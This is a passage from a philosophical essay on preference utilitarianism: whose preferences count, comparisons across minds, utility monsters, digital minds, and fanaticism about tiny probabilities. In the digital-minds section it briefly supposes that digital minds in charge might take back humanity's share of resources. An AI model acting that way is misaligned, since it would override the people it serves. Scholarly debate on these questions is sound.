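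One could instead set a stricter test for having preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, attributes beliefs and desires to a system only when this explains its behaviour better than its physics or design would. We can explain everything a thermostat does by its sensor and switch, so it fails the test. A corporation may pass, because the easiest way to predict what an oil company will do is often to assume that it wants profits. Its preference would then count in addition to those of its shareholders and staff. Tomasik doesn't care about companies apart from the people in them, but he is more inclined to care about unconscious aliens with goals of their own. He suspects that this is because he finds it easier to imagine being an alien than being a company, which is not an impartial reason.

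Requiring consciousness would probably exclude both thermostats and companies. But preference utilitarians usually hold that a person's preference can be satisfied without the person feeling anything or even finding out, as when the stranger in Parfit's example recovers. So they need to explain why a being must be able to feel for its preferences to count. One possible answer, which Carlsmith suggests, is that only a conscious being has a point of view from which the world can look better or worse.

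The two accounts may also disagree less than they seem to. Tomasik discusses an argument by the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan that general intelligence requires consciousness. In Shanahan's view, a mind can solve unfamiliar problems only if many of its parts work together and share information widely, and according to one leading theory this sharing is consciousness. If so, any Clippy that can solve unfamiliar problems is conscious. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber disagrees and thinks the best possible problem solvers would not need anything like consciousness.

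Behaviour may show that a mind has preferences without showing what they are. Tomasik imagines an artificial mind whose emotional centre sends a signal that is reversed before it reaches the part controlling its actions. Such a mind might feel a burn as terrible and still keep its hand in the fire. He would give most weight to what the emotional centre registered, and compares the behaviour to the result of a rigged election. This seems right, but it means that we can't identify an unfamiliar mind's preferences without deciding which of its parts to treat as the best evidence of them.

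### Present AI systems

The same dispute affects AI systems that already exist. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss programs from 2023 that lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Each combined a language model with text files that recorded its memories and goals. One of them, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and adjusted its plans. On most theories of desire, it wanted the party. If a life goes well when one gets what one wants, the party was good for the program, whether or not it was conscious. Heathwood would object that only genuine attraction to something counts, not a mere disposition to pursue it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that pursuing a basic goal by ordinary reasoning might amount to attraction, but a program could presumably plan a party by reasoning without being attracted to it. *Artificial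 Persons* (2026) lists several other philosophers who think that AI systems could have moral standing without consciousness. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes a similar case based on desire and agency, but treats Veit's argument that welfare requires sentience as a serious alternative. It adds that giving such systems moral consideration would not require granting them full moral status or ceasing to shut them down.

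In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested whether language models choose what they say they prefer. They asked Anthropic's Claude models what they would most like to discuss, then let them explore four virtual rooms containing messages on those topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. In later rounds they attached costs and rewards to the choices. The models' choices generally matched their stated preferences, some more closely than others. But when Tagliabue and Dung reworded the prompts for a wellbeing questionnaire without changing their meaning, the models' answers changed. They assumed for the experiments that the models could have welfare, and they are uncertain whether they measured it.

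### Looking for preferences in a physical world

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to avoid drawing a line between things with preferences and things without. He imagines a very simple physical world called a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states. A fixed rule determines every cell's next state. Nothing in this world is labeled an "agent", and there are only patterns of cells, which Oesterheld calls structures.

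For any structure and any utility function u, he asks how likely it is that the structure wants to maximise u. He treats this as the question of whether someone who wanted to maximise u had chosen the structure, and answers it with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(u given the structure) = P(the structure given u) × P(u) / P(the structure).

P(u) is the plausibility of the goal u before we look at the structure, and is higher for goals that take fewer symbols to describe. P(the structure given u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent with that goal would choose this structure out of all possible ones. It is higher if the structure promotes the goal well and few other structures do. For example, almost everything increases disorder, so we learn little about a thing's goals from seeing it increase disorder.

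The table applies the method to a thermostat, with invented numbers and only three possible goals.

| Goal | Probability beforehand | Chance of choosing a thermostat | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room at 22.5 degrees | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Keep it at any other temperature | 1% | 1 in a billion | about 0% |
| None | 98% | 1 in a million | 9% |

A rock would suit all three goals equally badly, so their probabilities would stay at 1, 1 and 98 per cent, and the two opposite goals would roughly cancel out. To calculate a structure's welfare, Oesterheld multiplies the value each utility function gives to the world's whole history by that function's probability, and adds up the results. He then adds up the welfare of every structure at every moment.

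Oesterheld's method partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that we can't distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposites using only behaviour and simplicity. Oesterheld can distinguish them because he assumes that structures are roughly rational. But this assumption makes it hard to recognise a repeated mistake. If Jack keeps smoking, the method will tend to imply that he wants to smoke.

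Oesterheld acknowledges other problems. Nobody could carry out the calculation, and the infinite sums may give different answers depending on the order of their terms. Trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and this is hard to check. The sum also seems to count the same person many times. Every finite set of cells is a structure, so the sum includes a person, the same person without one hair, and so on. Large bodies contain far more of these overlapping structures than small ones, and might gain extra weight for that reason alone.

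Oesterheld also sets aside the problem that Harsanyi's theorem left open, which is that we can rescale any utility function freely and so change its weight in the sum.

### Putting two beings on one scale

Suppose Ann and Ben have to agree on one of three outcomes.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Total if we double Ben's numbers | 10 | 12 | 20 |
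| Total if we halve Ben's numbers | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |

A and C tie at first. If we double Ben's numbers, C wins, and if we halve them, A wins. As with Ana's numbers for the clinic and the road, we can't tell from Ben's choices which scale to use.

Some comparisons of welfare between people are obvious. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of a man who donates five dollars towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. The child gains far more than the man loses, and a theory of welfare that can't account for this must be false. A hedonist can make such comparisons by looking for similarities between people's brain states, but a preference theorist has only each person's separate ranking of outcomes.

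We usually compare different people's preferences by assuming, as Harsanyi did, that people are psychologically much alike. If Ben cries, loses sleep and works for months to get C, while Ann shrugs when she loses A, we conclude that Ben cares more. With some caution, we can extend this to animals whose nervous systems resemble ours. Tomasik proposes doing this by treating a decision as an election among neurons, in which the strength of a preference depends on how many neurons vote and how large the majority is. The preference for pulling a hand out of scalding water is strong because very many neurons vote and a large majority favor it.

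None of this helps much with Clippy, because it doesn't cry or have neurons. Suppose its program adds 1 to a running score for each paperclip, and an engineer changes the 1 to 1,000. Clippy will behave as before. It would be strange to conclude that paperclips now matter to it a thousand times as much, but it would be just as arbitrary to treat the original number as the right one.

### Giving everyone an equal range

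The most obvious remedy is to score each being's worst outcome 0 and its best 10. Ann and Ben's original numbers already fit this rule, so A and C tie. We can apply the rule to any mind that has a best and a worst outcome, without knowing anything about its feelings or brain.

However, other rules treat people just as equally and give different answers. If we equalise the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of their numbers, we shrink Ben's scale by about 2 per cent, and A wins by 10 to 9.8. If we count only rankings, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, all three outcomes tie.

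Equal ranges can also give too much weight to trivial preferences. Tomasik imagines a creature with only two possible lives, one in which it eats 62 cookies and one in which it eats 63. If its preferences are given the same range as those of a person who will either have a fulfilling life or die after days of torture, the last cookie matters as much as sparing the person that death.

The results also depend on which outcomes we include. Suppose we add an outcome D, in which someone tortures Ann. Nobody wants to choose D, but Ann rates it at −90 and Ben rates it at 0. When we rescale Ann's ratings to run from 0 to 10, her scores for A, B and C become 10, 9.6 and 9. Adding Ben's scores gives totals of 10, 12.6 and 19, so C wins easily. Ann has lost most of her influence because her very low rating of D pushes her other scores close together.

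Giving every mind an equal range has the attractive consequence of reducing the influence of minds with vast ambitions, but it gives a great deal of influence to minds that care about a single thing. Suppose the universe has enough metal for a billion billion paperclips, Clippy values each one equally, and our factory would make a billion. The factory would then move Clippy only a billionth of the way along its range. If a woman would lose half of her range by dying, it would take over 500 million Clippies to outweigh her. But a robot that wanted only this factory would have its whole range at stake and could outweigh her alone.

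### Extended preferences

In his argument from impartiality, Harsanyi asked us to choose as if we might turn out to be anyone, with that person's tastes. Philosophers call preferences between such lives extended preferences, and Harsanyi also used them to compare people. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish, but Makena may prefer being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish to being herself and eating meat. Her preferences then rank both lives on a common scale. Some philosophers object that it makes no sense to prefer being someone else. Greaves and Lederman reply that we can have preferences about things we know are not the case, just as a sick woman can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick.

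People may have different extended preferences, and we would then have to decide whose to use. Harsanyi thought that everyone's would coincide if we described the lives in enough detail. He argued that if one person prefers an adventurous life with a taste for adventure and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet, they disagree only because the descriptions leave out what caused those tastes. Two people who knew all the causes would agree, he thought, because everyone's preferences follow the same psychological laws.

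Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from Broome. Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil the reverse. She would rather be an academic with an academic's upbringing and tastes than a banker with a banker's, and he would rather be the banker. Their different histories explain why they disagree, but they still disagree once those histories are described.

Olga may even think so little of a banker's tastes that, if she had to have them, she would rather be an academic and leave them unsatisfied. If we count such opinions, we can't always respect both what each person wants for their own life and what everyone agrees about when comparing different lives. Greaves and Lederman show that respecting both can produce a circular ranking.

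To avoid this, we could call one life better than another only if no fully informed person prefers the other. But informed people disagree about so much that we could then compare very few people's lives. If even one of them regarded education as harmful, we couldn't say that a person's education made her better off than an otherwise similar person without it.

We could go further and say that nobody is fully informed and rational unless their extended preferences match the facts about who is better off. All fully informed and rational people would then have the same extended preferences, but only by definition. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that one plus one equals two because a rational person believes it, and then defining a rational person as someone who believes the truths of mathematics.

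Extended preferences do even worse when we include other kinds of minds. Clippy would presumably prefer to be whichever of Olga and Neil caused more paperclips to exist. If we count its opinion, it will disagree with humans about almost every pair of lives. If we leave it out, humans alone decide how much Clippy's preferences matter, which is not impartial. Harsanyi's argument can't resolve this, because it relies on psychological laws that need not apply to Clippy.

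Greaves and Lederman recommend that preference theorists find another basis for comparing beings. They could compare the structure of beings' rankings, as the equal-range rule does, or accept that some beings simply want things more than others do, as when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does. This second view may be true of any two minds, including Ann and Clippy, but it gives us no way to find out which of them wants something more.

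We could also measure how strong a preference is by the money and bargaining power a being can use to satisfy it. This works even for a robot whose mind we don't understand. But a billionaire would then have a stronger claim to a winter coat than a homeless girl, and animals and babies would count only if someone more powerful cared about them.

### The utility monster

A single being with enormously strong preferences is a problem for preference utilitarianism even if it wants ordinary things. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, which gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He objected that utilitarianism seems to require that we all "be sacrificed in the monster's maw" to increase total utility.

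Suppose a village has a hundred loaves. A villager gains 10 units of utility from her first loaf and less from each further one, so a utilitarian would normally share them out. But if a monster gains 1,000 from every loaf, however many it has eaten, a utilitarian would have to give it all hundred. Barabo observes that the monster could be completely selfish and still meet every utilitarian obligation, while everyone else would have to give up their lives for it.

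Preference utilitarians can answer the utility monster objection in a way that hedonists can't. Multiplying all of a creature's utilities by a thousand wouldn't change its choices, so we can't identify a utility monster by what it chooses. If choices are our only evidence, we have no grounds for calling any creature a monster, and scaling everyone's utilities to the same range would prevent it from taking everything. But the same reasoning would prevent us from saying that a homeless girl wants a coat more than a billionaire wants a slightly better yacht. To keep that judgement, we have to believe that some preferences really are stronger than others, and we then need a reason to think that human preferences are the strongest possible.

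One could accept Nozick's conclusion on the grounds that a starving man has a better claim to a loaf than a well-fed one, and the monster's need is greater still. That is consistent, but we understand the starving man's claim because we know what hunger is like, and we have no similar experience of what the monster feels. Parfit thought it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human lives. He pointed out, however, that a large enough population could have the same effect, and we can imagine large populations.

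### Minds that can be copied

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds, meaning conscious or intelligent beings that run on computers, may make both kinds of monster possible. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more wellbeing out of its resources than a human can. A digital mind might need far fewer resources than a person and think thousands of times faster. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If a month of each life counts equally, giving the energy to the digital minds would do 120 times as much good.

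Designers of digital minds could also give them preferences that are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are wishing that there be at least fourteen stars and that someone press a particular red button at least once. They find it harder to say what it would mean for a mind to have superhumanly strong preferences, because of the scaling problem. Rules that give everyone an equal say would mostly exclude such minds, but Shulman and Bostrom object that these rules might give a thermostat as much weight as a complex mind and ignore the emotions we ordinarily use to judge how much someone cares.

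*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't distinguish between one mind outweighing us and many minds jointly outweighing us. Equal ranges protect us only against the single mind. Suppose that pressing the red button would flood a valley and kill a million people, each of whom would lose half of her range. If a company has made 500,001 minds that want only for someone to press it, their preferences outweigh those of the people in the valley.

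Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether a copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. Even if exact copies don't count separately, the company could easily make each mind slightly different, for instance by giving each one a different favourite colour.

Another option is to divide one mind's weight among all its copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for elections, under which anyone who copied herself might have to share her vote with the copies. This makes sense as a political rule because it stops people from winning elections by paying for more copies, but it is harder to defend as a claim about how much each copy matters. Shulman and Bostrom also endorse the principle that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. If the copies are conscious and each is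 a separate being, an impartial preference utilitarian has to count each one fully.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on a simple utilitarian view, we should give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful. They recommend a compromise in which the digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get the rest. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it over 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because they expect digital minds to make the world enormously rich. The compromise is appealing if we are unsure which moral theory is true, or if each side could harm the other. But a preference utilitarian who is certain of her theory has no principled reason to stop at 99.99 per cent.

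The digital minds might also take back the humans' share once they were in charge. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider creating a large majority of digital minds that want humans to keep it, so that satisfying those minds' preferences would protect us. They ask whether engineering minds to agree with us would be wrong, much as we might object to parents who engineered their children's opinions. A preference utilitarian also has to ask whether some other mind would be easier to satisfy. For example, a mind that wants only a red button pressed would be content even if humans were left with nothing.

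## Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Harsanyi measures how strongly people want things by the gambles they would accept. Most gambles an observer can watch people accept or refuse are small, so she has to extrapolate to larger ones. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this can lead to absurd conclusions.

Suppose Ruth would refuse a coin toss that might lose her $100 or gain her $110, however rich or poor she was. This seems merely cautious. But if she maximises the expected utility of her total wealth, she must also refuse a toss that might lose her $1,000 or gain her any sum, even a billion dollars.

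The proof assumes that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to Ruth as she gets richer. Because she refuses the small bet, the $110 she might gain is worth no more to her than the $100 she might lose. On average, then, a dollar of the gain is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar of the loss. The bet covers a range of $210, and the dollar at the top of that range is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at the bottom. Since she would refuse the same bet at any level of wealth, a dollar loses at least another eleventh of its value over every further $210. Once she has gained $21,000, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. If a dollar is worth 1 unit to her now, all the money she could ever gain is worth at most

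210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310 units.

Rabin gets sharper figures by comparing blocks of money instead of single dollars. Let r be the utility Ruth would lose with her next $100. Gaining $110 is worth at most r, the next $110 at most 10/11 of r, and so on, so all possible gains together are worth at most 11r. Losses get worse as they mount up. The first two losses of $100 cost her at least r each, the next two at least 1.1r each, and the two after that at least 1.21r each. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least

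2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) = 12.2r,

which no gain can make up for. The last column below agrees with the table Rabin published.

| Possible loss | Utility lost, at least | Gain she must still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 4.2r | $550 |
| $600 | 6.6r | $990 |
| $800 | 9.3r | $2,090 |
| $1,000 | 12.2r | Any sum |

The result hardly depends on how Ruth would behave if she were very rich. If she refuses the small bet only while she has less than $300,000, then with $290,000 she must still refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance of gaining about $718,000.

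A preference utilitarian who inferred Ruth's utilities from her small bets would rather save twelve people like her from losing $100 each than give one of them a billion dollars.

Rabin thought people refuse such bets mainly because of loss aversion, which also seems to explain the mug prices. Someone who judges each bet by what she would gain or lose, and gives losses twice the weight of gains, will refuse to risk $100 for $110 but accept risking $1,000 for $2,100. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes a similar reply by Cox and Sadiraj, who hold that the problem affects only the expected utility of wealth, not that of income. Their reply makes Ruth's choices look sensible again, but a preference utilitarian then has two utilities for the same bank balance, depending on whether she rose or fell to it. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for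 Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, proved that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility, so keeping total wealth and giving up expected utility doesn't easily solve the problem either.

One could instead show Ruth the proof and ask which refusal she wants to keep. Most people would surely take the chance of a billion dollars and admit that they had been too careful with the $100. So idealisation may well give a clear answer when the stakes are sums of money.

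### A limit for each person but none for the total

Ruth's utility has a ceiling, so no fortune, however large, can tempt her if the chance of winning it is small enough. One might hope that a ceiling on everyone's utility would protect preference utilitarians in the same way.

It does not. Suppose each person has a single preference, which counts as 1 if we satisfy it and 0 if we don't. We can satisfy the preferences of 10,000 people for certain, or take a one in 10¹⁵ chance (one in a million billion) of satisfying those of 10²⁰ people. The expected totals are

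certain option: 10,000

gamble: 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000.

The gamble's expected total utility is ten times that of the alternative, although the gamble will almost certainly satisfy nobody. Each person's utility is at most 1, but the total can keep growing as long as the number of people can. A fixed population limits the total, but with 10²⁰ people the limit is far too high to change the result.

Far fewer than 10²⁰ people are alive today, but *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) quotes an estimate by Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³. Bostrom used this estimate to argue that even minute reductions in the risk of human extinction are worth a great deal. Those people would exist only if humanity survived, so a preference utilitarian who agrees with Fehige that creating satisfied desires adds no value can ignore this argument. But a similar argument about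 frustrated desires still applies to him. If there were a one in 10¹⁵ risk that 10²⁰ people would come to exist, each with a frustrated wish, he would have to frustrate 10,000 people now to remove it.

Acting on small chances is often right. In Russell's example, Kayla has a cough that is probably an allergy, but she misses her mother's birthday because she might have COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. It is hard to say where such caution should stop.

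### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a series of trades and argue that stopping at any point causes trouble. A woman on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. She accepts. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and continues multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 with each new offer.

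| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she dies that night. Any theory that ranks such tickets must have one of these features:

- It is reckless. However good a certain outcome is, and however tiny a chance, some finite prize is large enough to make the tiny chance of it better.
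- It is timid. At some point it allows her to refuse a slightly lower chance of a prize, no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
- It is intransitive. Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

If the tickets satisfied people's preferences instead of giving years of life, each trade would multiply the expected total by 9.99. A preference utilitarian who adds up expected utilities would therefore make every trade, and so counts as reckless. Giving up transitivity wouldn't avoid this, because without it there is no utility function to add up.

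A preference utilitarian could be timid by putting a ceiling on the total itself, but then what we ought to do would depend on things our choice doesn't affect. Suppose we score the world at T/(T + 10), where T is the number of satisfied preferences in thousands, so that the score never reaches 1. We can satisfy 10,000 preferences for certain or take an even chance of satisfying 25,000.

| Preferences satisfied in the past | Added by the certain 10,000 | Added by the even chance of 25,000 |
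|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000097 | 0.000120 |

Whether we should gamble depends on how many people got what they wanted in the past, perhaps thousands of years ago.

A theory with a ceiling also requires choices as cautious as Ruth's. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years in return for one more second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is close enough to the ceiling, the theory implies refusing the offer.

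Another way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities. The simplest version fails because every particular way the future could go is extremely improbable if described in enough detail, and we can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version that discounts only unusually good or bad results. But even on their version, a probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than a probability just above the threshold of creating one.

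They find recklessness hard to accept too. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads and satisfy two people's preferences if that happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected total (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite. The gamble is then better than any result it can produce. Whoever played it would want to swap the result for another go, however well it had turned out.

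A reckless theory also ranks any chance of an infinite prize above any finite prize. This violates the continuity axiom, on which Harsanyi's utilities depend. A preference utilitarian who allows infinite outcomes can therefore no longer use the utilities that led to recklessness.

### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that we should accept the reckless answer, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria or pay for research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. He concludes that funding the research is better.

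Some of his reasons should appeal to anyone who counts people equally. He argues that if one gamble is better than another, it should stay better when we multiply all the values at stake by the same number. A ceiling breaks this rule because further gains count for less and less. That makes sense for money, but the ten-millionth person's preference should count as much as the first person's.

Wilkinson's most original argument relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Suppose a critic of fanaticism thinks a particular long shot is no better than a safe option. She is also unsure how good life was in the Indus Valley civilisation, which ended more than three thousand years ago and which neither option can affect. Wilkinson shows that if her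 uncertainty is spread widely enough, adding this uncertain value to both options can make the long shot stochastically dominant, so she has to prefer it. Yet she knows that if archaeologists found out exactly how good those lives were, she would go back to thinking the long shot no better, whatever they had found.

Russell is not persuaded by such arguments, because the principles behind them conflict with fanaticism itself. One of them is separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. The coin-tossing gamble above, W, is clearly, if slightly, better than either of two other gambles, X and Y, which each have a half chance of satisfying one person, a quarter chance of satisfying three, an eighth of satisfying seven, and so on. By separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy should be better than playing X here and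 Y there.

But Russell can link the gambles with one extra coin flip. On heads, X satisfies one person and Y satisfies one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, the numbers are swapped. Each gamble still has the chances described, but together they always satisfy twice as many people as W. So the combination of X and Y is worse than two plays of W and also exactly as good, which is a contradiction.

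The contradiction arises only with gambles that have infinitely many possible results, so one can keep separability for simpler gambles. Russell shows that restricted versions of the principles still support fanaticism, though he says he does not know whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson has since defended an argument of this kind against Russell in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Bottomley and Williamson continued the debate in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024), which appeared in the January 2025 issue of *Ethics*, the journal that had published Wilkinson's original paper.

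Restricting separability seems reasonable to me only as a repair, not as an explanation.

 Distant galaxies don't become relevant just because a gamble has infinitely many possible results.

### Preferences at one in a million billion

Wilkinson doubts our intuitions against fanaticism because people handle small probabilities badly. In studies he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million.

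This is a fair reason to distrust the intuitions, but it also leaves a preference utilitarian with little to idealise. If people treat 1 per cent as zero, we can't infer from their choices how much they care about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance. Telling them the odds would correct any false beliefs, but wouldn't settle how much weight to give such a small chance.

Suppose Leah would always trade the certainty of satisfying some number of people for a one in ten chance of satisfying twelve times as many. If we start with 10,000 people and link fifteen of these trades, she ends up with a one in 10¹⁵ chance of satisfying about 1.5 × 10²⁰ people. The axioms of independence and transitivity commit her to preferring this to satisfying the original 10,000 for certain. If she is appalled, she can restore consistency by accepting the long shot or by refusing one of the trades. She could do either, as Savage could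 with his gambles, and in both cases she might be forming a new preference rather than discovering one she already had.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would say that Leah doesn't have to do either. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), he replies to Beckstead and Thomas that people can set decision theory aside when it gives bad results, just as they lived without it for most of history. Leah can follow this advice, but a preference utilitarian who follows it has no utilities to add up when the stakes are this large.

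Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, gives an argument that assumes much less about people. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A rescue boat would certainly reach the small island, but has a one in three chance of reaching the large one. When nobody knows who is on which island, each of the five has a 1/5 chance of rescue if the boat heads for the small island, and a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance if it heads for the large one. Heading for the large island is therefore better for everyone. Kowalczyk adds that it doesn't matter morally which people we save, so the large island is still the better choice when we know who is where.

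The same reasoning applies to the 10,000 and the 10²⁰. If nobody knows which group she is in, the certain option gives each person about one chance in 10¹⁶ of getting what she wants, and the gamble about one in 10¹⁵. Each person only has to prefer a larger chance to a smaller one, without deciding how much a tiny chance is worth. Even someone who usually ignores tiny chances could use the difference to break a tie. A preference utilitarian can hardly object, since he respects unanimous preferences and counts everyone equally. Kowalczyk admits that his principles contradict one another when infinitely many people might exist, and suggests that "better" may have no single meaning in such cases.

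He also gives a reason to hesitate over any particular long shot. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a one in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, with a margin of error of one in 100 quadrillion. The expected number of lives saved is then between 0.25 and 2.25, so we can't tell whether the donation is better than saving one person for certain. In the choice between the 10,000 and the 10²⁰, the gamble is worse if the true chance is below one in 10¹⁶, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish a chance that small from one in 10¹⁵.

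## Whether failure in strange cases counts against the theory

Nobody will ever have to choose between helping 10,000 people and taking a one in 10¹⁵ chance of helping 10²⁰. A defender of preference utilitarianism may therefore wonder why the theory's implications for such a choice matter.

Suppose a benevolent planner has a machine that can rewrite everyone's preferences overnight. Each person now has 100 equally strong preferences, 70 of which are satisfied. After the rewrite, each would have 300 new ones, all for things that are already the case, such as the sky being blue. Their moods would not change. If a satisfied preference adds 1 and a frustrated one subtracts 1, each person now scores 70 − 30 = 40. With the machine, each would score 300 − 100 = 200, even if we count all 100 lost preferences as frustrated.

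Someone who agrees with Fehige that new satisfied preferences add nothing will count −30 without the machine and −100 with it, so she can refuse it. But perhaps losing a preference doesn't frustrate it, as when a man stops wanting to go skydiving. In that case the total with the machine is 0, which is again better than the total without it.

Hardly anyone thinks the planner should switch it on. A preference utilitarian can distrust that reaction, or apply the theory only to more ordinary cases. She can also count something other than preferences, or give up maximising.

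### Hare's two levels

Hare (1978) argues in *Moral Conflicts* that we think about morality at two levels. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles that we learned as children and feel strongly about, such as not lying. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage. He is sure he ought to lie to the guards, but he would still feel guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. We need such principles because we can't learn very complicated ones, often have no time to think, and easily persuade ourselves that a convenient lie does more good than harm.

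At the critical level we set these feelings aside and look for a judgement we could accept whichever position we occupied, which Hare thinks leads to utilitarian answers. He describes everyone as a mixture of an archangel, who has superhuman knowledge and no weaknesses and would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" (George Orwell's word), who can manage only intuitive thinking.

We also have to use critical thinking to choose which principles to teach. To explain this choice, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes the good that comes of people acting on a principle from the good that comes of their intending to act on it. A rule allowing adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might do more good than a flat ban if everyone applied it honestly. But it might do less good than the ban if there were many would-be seducers who were good at deceiving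 themselves.

Hare gives rare cases little weight in choosing these principles, because we need them for the world we live in. If seat belts reduce injuries in 95 per cent of severe crashes and increase them in 5 per cent, we should wear them, even though a belt might trap someone in a burning car. He says much the same about a well-known objection to utilitarianism, in which a sheriff hangs an innocent man for the general good and somehow knows that nobody will ever find out. He thinks we are horrified because we were brought up well, and that our upbringing prepared us for situations in which a sheriff can't know this. Hare (1999) says in *Essays on bioethics* that we should ask what our intuitions ought to be, rather than what they are.

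Hare argued the same way about slavery. *Slaves and Citizens* (2009) describes his imaginary land of Juba, where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all, and poor but free people from a neighbouring island regularly ask to join. Hare accepted that it could be right not to abolish slavery there, but he thought real masters would be very unlikely to stay so humane.

The planner's machine is a similar case. We couldn't trust any actual government with it, and a strong revulsion against tampering with minds does a lot of good. A planner who thinks he is an archangel is probably mistaken and should leave the machine alone. But if he is one, and the figures are right, Hare's approach implies that he should switch it on and that our horror is not evidence against doing so.

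Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie doubted that one person could think at both levels. If the planner knows that his revulsion is only a useful habit, it may not hold him back when he believes he has found an exception. Hare answered that a commander can think about tactics, the aim of victory and the general principles of war in the same battle. This example shows that a person can think in several ways at once, but not that he can still feel bound by a principle he believes to be false in the case before him.

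Hare can ignore our intuitions only because he thinks he can derive utilitarianism from the meaning of moral words. Someone who doubts that derivation, for the reasons Rabinowicz gave, needs other grounds for accepting the theory. For most people, these will include its answers about patients like Ron, which seem sensible because of our intuitions. We would then need a reason to trust our reaction to Ron's pneumonia but not our reaction to the machine. The greater familiarity of Ron's case is only a partial reason, since people have plenty of experience of others trying to change what they want.

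Hare's answer also applies only where the theory gives a clear verdict that we dislike. The trustee got two answers when he asked what a fully informed Irene would want, and we had no common scale for comparing Clippy's preferences with a human being's. Nobody has to overcome a prejudice in these cases, and an archangel who knew every fact would still have to choose a procedure and a scale. Hare also never settled which preferences the archangel should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he inclined towards counting all of them, and it seems to follow that a preference counts for more the longer someone has it. A town of young people, who would live with their new preferences for decades, would then have more reason to use the machine than a town of pensioners.

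### How outlandish a case may be

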